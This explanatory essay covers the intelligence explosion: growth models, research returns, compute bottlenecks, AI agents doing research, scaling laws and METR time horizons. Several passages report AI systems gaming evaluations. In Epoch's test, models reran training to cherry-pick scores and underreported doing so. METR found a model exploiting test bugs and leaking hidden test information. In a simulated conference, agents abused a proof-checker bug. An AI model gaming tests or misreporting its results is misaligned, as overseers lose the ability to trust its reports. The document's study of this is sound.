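- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.
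- β (beta) measures how quickly research gets harder. If β is 0, it never does. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces half the growth rate once the software is four times better.

While people do the research, E rises only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does the research, better software also means more researchers, because once A has doubled, the same chips can run twice as many of them. E then grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes (with a new constant c)

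growth rate of A = c · A^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Solomonoff's 1985 equation for the price of computing is the case in which λ is 1 and β is 0. He assumed that research never gets harder, which is a large part of why his model predicted runaway growth.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(−(λ−β)) times as long as the one before it. If λ − β is 0.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, and if it is −0.2, each takes about 15% more.

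| | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 | 12 | 13.8 |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 | 12 | 20.9 |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 | 12 | 41.8 |
| All ten together | 70 | 120 | 242 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. In the accelerating case, the first ten take under six years, and all later doublings together take only about two more. The total time converges to 12/(1 − 2^(−0.2)), or about 93 months, at which point A would become infinite. In the slowing case, A never stops growing, but the first ten doublings take about twenty years.

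No real system would follow the first curve to month 93, because the 31st doubling would have to take less than six days, and training a large model from scratch takes months. Software on a fixed set of chips can also improve only so far, because any task needs some minimum number of operations. Better chips would raise that limit, but people or machines would have to manufacture them and find the electricity to run them. As the software approached its limit, β would rise until it exceeded λ, and the curve would bend into an S-shape. Whether there would be an intelligence explosion therefore depends on how steep the curve gets before it bends and how high it is by then.

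The table also leaves out any jump in research effort when AI takes over the research. If effort suddenly increased 100-fold and λ were 0.5, progress would immediately become ten times as fast. The first doubling would take about five weeks, and even with λ − β = −0.2, the ten doublings would take two years instead of twenty. So there could be a very large burst of progress even if λ did not exceed β, but it would fade.

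### Estimates of the returns

*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines whether software improvements alone could produce runaway progress, without any additional chips. The answer depends on r, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when the research effort put into it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Eth and Davidson looked at how quickly past research had made AI algorithms more efficient, and concluded that the feedback loop of AI improving AI software could overcome diminishing returns.

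Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, added the initial jump in speed and the distance to the limits of software. Their range for r ran from about 0.4 to 3.6, which includes the table's cases of r below 1 and r above 1. They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation would fit more than three years' worth of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten years' worth.

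The historical estimates behind r are hard to correct for growth in compute. Researchers had increasing compute for experiments while they were making algorithms more efficient, so some of the progress attributed to more research effort may have come from more compute. In a software-only explosion, compute would stay the same, so r could be lower than estimated. But r could also be higher, because the estimates are based on human researchers, and a machine might be better at choosing which experiments to run.

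Hardware and investment matter as well as software. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 growth model by Davidson and others, which covers the economic conditions under which automating AI research would lead to explosive growth. Genewein's group thinks nobody yet has the data to predict the course of self-improvement. They propose looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws", formulas for predicting from the early stages of self-improvement where it would level off.

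### Whether ideas get harder to find too quickly

The philosopher David Thorstad made the best-known case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that the claim that growth would keep accelerating is extraordinary, and that its supporters had not provided the strong evidence it needs. In his view, good ideas normally become harder to find, and any step that machines cannot speed up will hold back the rest. He also noted that in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear gains in performance.

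The last point depends heavily on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating can be an exponential rise on another scale. For an intelligence explosion, the relevant quantity is how much AI research a system can do, which a chess rating doesn't measure.

Diminishing returns are a more serious problem. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in 2020 that productivity per researcher typically falls as a field matures. They estimated that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

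Over about forty years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly twenty times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with almost five doublings of the result, so r was nearly 5. In the growth model, such a high r favors an intelligence explosion. If research effort had risen in proportion to the transistors, it would have grown about a millionfold, and progress would have accelerated enormously. That did not happen because transistors could not do research. The calculation does not give r for AI software, but it shows that r can stay well above 1 even as ideas get much harder to find.

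Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson defended the possibility of an intelligence explosion in 2025, and Davidson's work with Eth contains the central reply to Thorstad. Progress can accelerate despite diminishing returns if research effort grows quickly enough to make up for them. In the growth model, research gets harder whenever β is above 0, but progress slows only when β is above λ. Thorstad is right that supporters have to show that λ is larger than β, and the estimates so far don't settle whether it is.

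Artificial researchers would also be much easier to multiply than human ones. Genewein and colleagues note that a company could run about twenty times as many copies of an artificial researcher within hours by moving chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. They estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year. At that rate, the 18-fold increase in researchers that Moore's law needed over decades would take a little more than a year at constant cost. These figures cover only the researchers' thinking, and they would also need to run experiments.

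MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect the same abundance of research labour to affect every science, and think it could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. The need for laboratory work would slow progress more in medicine than in computer science. AI research is unusual because most of its experiments run on computers, but those computers are expensive and scarce.

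### Whether compute would limit the research

AI researchers spend much of their time testing ideas by training models. If a million artificial researchers had to share the chips that a thousand people used before, they might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. How much this would slow them depends on whether extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments.

Economists can express this with a formula much like the family of averages that Fourati applied to test scores. Let K be the compute available for experiments, L the amount of thinking, and

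research output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ (rho) says how easily one replaces the other. Suppose K stays at 1 and L rises from 1 to 1,000. If ρ is 0.5, output rises to about 266, because clever planning can largely make up for missing experiments. If ρ is −1, output rises only to about 2, and no amount of further thinking will get it past that. In the second case, a software-only explosion would end almost as soon as it began.

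In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which case is closer to the truth, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, compute and researchers could replace each other fairly easily. In a second model, which allowed for the growing size of the best AI systems and of the experiments needed to improve them, each was of little use without the other. The two models lead to opposite conclusions about an intelligence explosion, and four companies over ten years are not much data.

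Eth and Davidson accept that experiments are expensive and that training from scratch takes months, but they think both problems can be worked around. With more efficient algorithms, experiments and training runs need less computation. After a fourfold gain in efficiency, a three-month training run would take about three weeks, if the company used the gain to save time instead of to build a bigger model. Better researchers may also need fewer experiments because they have better hunches. However, some improvements may work only in large models, in which case researchers would have to keep testing on larger models, and this would use up the savings.

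Work that AI has not yet learned to do is another bottleneck. If researchers spend half their time writing code and half on everything else, and every project needs both in fixed proportions, then even instantaneous coding would only double their output. The gain could be larger if they can switch to projects that need more code and less of everything else. Thomas Kwa, of the evaluation organisation METR, has used models of this kind to estimate what a large increase in code at Anthropic implies for research as a whole, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

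### Evidence from AI systems doing research

AI agents are already good at AI research when they can measure their success with a single number. In one contest run by Prime Intellect, an AI company, agents had to train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error in as few steps as possible. They began with a version that needed 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed record was 2,600. They knew a better version existed but had to find it themselves. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents have beaten expert human performance on this kind of task.

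Inventing a new method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a technique for the later stages of training. Epoch compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access to improve on a strong existing baseline.

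Sol's method achieved at most 35% of SDPO's gain, and it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Sol's improvement also seemed to come from copying existing methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, which can make a useless method appear to work. If scores vary randomly around an average, the best of ten runs is typically about one and a half standard deviations above it. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. If people have to check every result for tricks like these, AI saves them much less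 time.

Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did better but still fell short of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of SDPO without saying so, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. So these models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out. But Epoch used only one invention, and chose one that had worked. Most human attempts to invent a training method fail too, and nobody knows how many human teams would have matched SDPO with the same budget.

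Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects instead of a single invention. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model's data have changed, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and chips for experiments. The researchers who had written the papers then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

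The agents were able to do the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions about this had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents' initial ideas also resembled those of the human authors. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial data sets, took a few failures as proof that an idea was wrong, and then made safer claims instead. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but chose a method after five. Both agents used less than half their budget.

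The agents also received plenty of criticism from AI reviewers, but they responded to basic objections by adding caveats when they should have started again. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results, unlike in Epoch's test. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures. Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, but they did not consider either paper borderline. The best models have improved since, so the same test might have a different result now.

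Newer models still have weaknesses in ordinary work, though. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Yet AI already seems to be speeding up AI research considerably. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusual access to the company's internal data. A small team spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

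The estimate is rough. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and including models from other companies reduced it to 1.4. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well it supports the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the removed evidence probably strengthens the case. He may be right, but METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

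The results of METR and Kirgis and colleagues can both be right. A person with good judgement and a tireless engineer can do much more together than either could alone, even if the engineer would fail without supervision. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier AI development is open-ended research and how much is raising well-defined scores. If it is mostly raising scores, today's agents could automate more of the work than their rejected papers suggest. Epoch AI has started a list of more than sixty AI research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI can automate it, which should eventually make this easier to judge.

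Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a doubling in speed is not evidence of compounding, because in the growth model any increase in research effort speeds up progress, whether λ is above or below β. To test for compounding, we would need to see whether progress kept accelerating with roughly constant compute after AI had taken over nearly all the work. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence that the effect of β is not about to outweigh that of λ, but Anthropic redacted parts of the analysis, including the part on bottlenecks.

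### Other routes beyond the human level

Recursive self-improvement is one of four routes to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe. If β is larger than λ, machines could still reach it through scaling, new methods or collectives of agents, though perhaps not quickly.

Scaling means using more compute, more data and larger models. It is the easiest route to forecast because researchers can extrapolate from years of measurements, but these are mostly of prediction error and benchmark scores. Nobody knows how much more compute a given gain in general intelligence would require. Even in chess, simply giving a brute-force search more compute works badly, and programs became much stronger by searching more selectively. Companies may also run short of human-written text to train on, money or electricity.

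Scaling can also mean running more copies of the same system. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A company that could barely afford one team of AI researchers could later afford thousands of such teams, even if the individual researchers were no smarter.

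New methods might overcome the limits of the present approach. Genewein and colleagues say there is fairly broad agreement that training a large network, adjusting it and then freezing its weights will not be enough for human-level AGI. Researchers are trying to add longer memories and the ability to keep learning during use. More radical changes, such as new kinds of hardware or a different way of training, are almost impossible to predict. Such a change could matter a great deal for the growth model. A new field usually has easy improvements that nobody has made yet, so research that had been getting harder for years might suddenly become easier.

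A collective of AGI systems might be superintelligent even if none of its members were. Human organisations are good at dividing up work, but they need layers of managers because nobody can talk to ten thousand people at once. An artificial chief executive might be able to. The members could also form markets and trade services with one another. Genewein and colleagues worry that today's collectives often consist of copies of one model with different instructions, whereas human groups benefit from having members who know different things. These collectives finish sooner because they work in parallel, but it is unclear whether they can solve many problems that one copy could not solve with more time.

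The routes can also reinforce one another. Cheaper compute lets a collective grow, the collective might find a new method, and that method might get more out of the same compute. A machine can also improve itself recursively through better data, without rewriting its own code, as DeepMind's AlphaZero showed with chess, shogi and Go. The program used a neural network to suggest moves and a search to improve on them, then trained the network on the improved moves and repeated the process. It became far better than any human player while its basic design stayed the same.

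Governments and companies could slow progress along any of these routes, for example after a serious accident. Competition between countries would make a slowdown harder to maintain, and rising profits would give companies a reason to resist it.

### Improving without a reliable test

AlphaZero's games still showed whether it was improving long after it had passed every human, because the rules of chess determine who has won, however strong the players are. A general system would have no such rule for judging whether it had become better at economics or at choosing which scientific question to study. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem, and they think it could be one of the most important practical barriers to recursive self-improvement.

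A poor test slows progress even when nobody cheats. Suppose a company tries 100 changes to a model, and their true effects vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the company could measure these effects perfectly, picking the best change would gain it about 2.5 points on average. If the measurements had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the apparent winner would often just be lucky, and the average gain would fall to about 0.8 points. More trials can reduce random error, but they use more compute and do not help if the test measures the wrong thing.

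Capable systems can also exploit a bad test. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. Sol had exploited bugs in the tests and submitted code that revealed hidden information about them. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. If a company used such scores to choose which model to develop next, it might select models that were better at cheating, believing they were better at engineering.

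One solution would be to have AI write the tests, so that evaluation improves along with everything else, but this does not work well yet. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at METR, covers capabilities that matter for automating AI research. The researchers asked models to design new evaluations and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

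AI reviewers may be more promising. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent's own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, and it noticed many of the flaws that human experts later criticised. A reliable reviewer could help train a better AI researcher by providing the scores for reinforcement learning. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. To test whether the reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones, the experiment would need to include some excellent papers.

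Once machines surpass humans, people can still check some answers they could not have found themselves, such as a mathematical proof or a faster program. They could hardly check a thirty-year plan for the economy, since they may not understand why it is better than their own and cannot wait decades for the result. Genewein and colleagues suggest judging machines by their progress on open-ended scientific problems, but discoveries are rare, so a company could go months without learning whether its latest change to a machine had helped.

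Automatic checks can also fail in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents spontaneously objected, tried to warn the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. These agents had no power to stop the cheating, but the experimenters thought it could have been contained if they had been given that power.

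Better proof checkers are easier to build than better judges of economic policy, so self-improvement could be rapid in some fields and stall in others. The resulting system might be superhuman at mathematics and programming but only moderately good at work whose results take years to judge. It could still speed up AI research a great deal, because much of that research is mathematics and programming. It is much less clear whether the system could then work out how to improve its judgement in the other fields without a reliable way to tell when it had succeeded.

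## What recent AI progress shows

Good and Turing could only guess how quickly machines would improve. Researchers now have years of measurements of how well language models predict text and of the length of the tasks they can complete. In 2026, AI systems also began solving famous open problems. This evidence all suggests fast progress, but the measurements differ on when progress sped up, and it is unclear how much of this progress carries over to ordinary work.

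### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula relating a model's prediction error, which researchers call its loss, to its size, data and compute. The simplest kind uses compute alone:

L = a × C^(−0.05)

L is the average loss per word or fragment of text, C is the compute spent on training, and a is a constant. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published an exponent of about this size in 2020. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so it cuts the loss by about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts 11% off what is left:

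| Compute | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 |

Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute, but the improvement is predictable. Developers can train a few small models, fit a curve to the results, and estimate how well a much larger model will predict text before training it.

The simple formula cannot hold forever, because some text is unpredictable. If someone tosses a coin and writes down the result, no model can do better than give it a probability of one half, which is a loss of 0.69 on that word. A more realistic formula therefore adds a floor, the loss of a perfect predictor, and the curve flattens as it approaches that floor. Nobody knows where the floor is for real text. Genewein and colleagues note that scaling laws have predicted improvements well over limited ranges, but simple ones sometimes break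 down.

### Growth in effective compute

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, multiplying yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms. The hardware figure is the most secure, since it rests on six decades of data, while the spending figure covers only the last decade. Multiplied together, these two figures roughly match the fourfold yearly growth in the compute that companies use for their largest training runs.

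The figure for algorithms is the least certain. It is based partly on the compute needed to match AlexNet, a neural network that did unusually well at recognising images in 2012. That compute has since fallen about threefold a year. A more recent estimate for modern systems is sixfold, which would raise the total from 11.25 to 22.5. After five years the two totals would differ by a factor of 32, but with an exponent of −0.05 this would change the loss by only 16%.

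Spending growth is the most likely to slow down. At 2.5 times a year, $1 billion in spending would become about $9.5 trillion in ten years. If spending stopped growing and the other trends continued, effective compute would still grow 4.5 times a year, and the loss would fall by about 7% a year instead of 11%. This estimate may be too optimistic, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms.

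### Why lower loss is not the same as more ability

Loss is an average over all the text in a test, and most words are easy to predict. A 300-word page of chemistry might contain one number that a reader could predict only by solving a problem. A model that cannot solve it might give the right number a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6 on that word. A model that can solve it might give 90%, for a loss of 0.1. This large difference in ability lowers the average loss on the page by only 0.015.

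Small improvements can also add up over a long task. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of its attempts. At 99.9% it finishes 90%. So a modest, predictable fall in the error rate can look like a new ability suddenly appearing. But you can't predict from the loss which ability will appear when. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's loss figures.

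Researchers normally measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so the measurement excludes any gains from later reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

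In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve without any change in loss. The study used reasoning models that anyone can download and scored them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At a fixed loss, scores rose about half as fast as they did for the best of these models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models.

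A capable model can even have a very high loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero. Because −log 0 is infinite, its average loss is infinite too, but it could still do almost anything an ordinary model can.

### OpenAI's loss data

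On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss record. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety limits. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely words.

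In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell at a rate of 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The yearly improvement in perplexity rose from about 2% to about 14%.

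This result is surprising because a scaling law predicts that, if effective compute grows at a steady rate, the loss will fall a little less each year in absolute terms. Taken literally, a loss that falls seven times as fast would require seven times as many tenfold increases in effective compute each year. If the old rate was one tenfold increase a year, the new rate would be seven, or a factor of about ten million. It is much more plausible that OpenAI's pretraining improved unusually slowly before 2026 and then caught up.

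gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, gave roughly this explanation in *gw's Shortform*, pointing out that OpenAI was widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could have fixed its problems, applied the improvements it had saved up, and then used computing capacity it had been holding for a model worth training. In that case the line is steep because OpenAI was clearing a backlog, and it should flatten when the backlog is gone.

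Alternatively, AI systems may have begun to speed up pretraining research. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027. Nine months of data from one company are not enough to distinguish these explanations, but another year or two should help, because gains from a backlog would end once it was used up.

Some also doubt the measurement. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change in its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into fragments. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so the loss per fragment can rise even when the model is no worse. This could have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but the change was made in 2024 and does not explain a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the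 shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

Other companies' data would be the best check. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Anthropic's loss has been falling too, but companies use different tokenizers and test text, so the two curves don't show which company has the better predictor.

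The loss data match the other measurements surprisingly badly. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up around late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models and the loss was nearly flat. The exception, WeirdML V2, allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, so it may test skills that reinforcement learning had neglected.

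Then in 2026 the loss began to fall faster, but the capability indexes did not rise any faster. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* ("METR proposes an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures", 2026), METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how well they use extra output. A model that gains a lot from long reasoning could then outscore one with a lower loss. If the hypothesis is right, neither loss nor benchmark scores alone are enough to track progress.

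### The length of task that AI can complete

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined it as how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts. It measures task difficulty, and the model itself usually works several times faster than a person.

METR gives models the same tasks as paid professionals. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes the current set: 157 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning, five in research engineering, and 66 software actions that take less than a minute. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded at it. METR then fits a curve for each model:

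log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes, and α and β are numbers that METR chooses to fit the results. Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and β is 0.7. Its chance of success is 50% on a one-hour task, about 33% on a two-hour task and about 80% on a 15-minute task. So its horizon at 80% reliability is about a quarter of its horizon at 50%.

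The horizons have grown very quickly:

| Model | Release | Time horizon at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

The estimates come from slightly different versions of the test, but this makes little difference to the pattern. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and re-estimated 14 models, most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error.

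From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, growing about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, estimated that it had more recently doubled about every 3.5 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. Its author expected growth to slow once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute. A company can very quickly increase the compute it uses for reinforcement learning while that is a small share of the total, but once the share is large, that compute can grow only as fast as the total.

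The test has also run short of hard tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, METR released a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that judgement lagged behind coding.

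### How much the time horizon can support

The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, though few people attempted each task and some failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

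A mistake of that size hardly matters for extrapolation. Getting from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 7.4 doublings. Starting from February 2026, those doublings would take until 2028 at four months each, or until 2030 at seven months each. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the starting point changes the answer by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate.

A more important question is whether every doubling is equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. They found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold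 increases. They do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. But METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead, and Cotra notes that these tend to be the long tasks. Nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again, or rises steeply, among tasks that take months.

The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect guide to whether a model can do it. METR found that among tasks about as long as GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model has an even chance at each two-hour task.

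The level also varies between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied the method to mathematical programming puzzles, treats its results as summaries of one benchmark, which depend on the people and tasks chosen.

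The harshest criticism is in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. For the best models at the start of September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

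The gap is probably real, but we know less about it than these numbers suggest. The 26.7-hour figure was extrapolated from ECI scores and is well above the 16 hours at which METR stopped trusting its own test. Real work also includes some requests that nobody could fulfil. If more than a fifth of requests were impossible, no system could reach 80% reliability. Naam discusses both objections.

If AI's time horizon were always 133 times shorter on real work than on benchmarks, real work would lag by only about seven doublings, or a little over two years at four months per doubling. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues, extrapolating from benchmarks will overestimate progress on real work by more each year. But five months is a short period, and OpenAI's staff may have given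 the newer models harder work.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Benchmarks consist of questions that somebody can already answer. The strongest results of 2026 include answers that nobody had.

AI models improved quickly on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. When it came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the one remaining problem that no earlier AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, which means it can no longer be used to measure whether models are improving.

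In the same month, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The question is whether a smoothly flowing fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The computer-checked proof shows that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours of work, which would take one person working full-time at an agent's speed about 440 years.

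The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If he is right, the agents still did a lot of difficult mathematics, but a person supplied an important idea.

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The question had been open since the late 1970s and concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The determinant has a shortcut that takes only thousands of steps, because the minus signs make most of the work cancel. The proofs show that the permanent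 has no comparable shortcut using additions and multiplications.

An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis also appeared in November. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how closely the prime numbers follow a simple formula, and many mathematicians had considered it the most important open problem in mathematics.

### What the proofs show about generality

These results show that language models can do more than repeat what they have read. The proofs were not in the training text, and they come from quite different parts of mathematics. Systems of the same general kind as these provers can also write programs and find security flaws, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess. Genewein and colleagues list other achievements, including translating a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux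 kernel and drafting patches for them.

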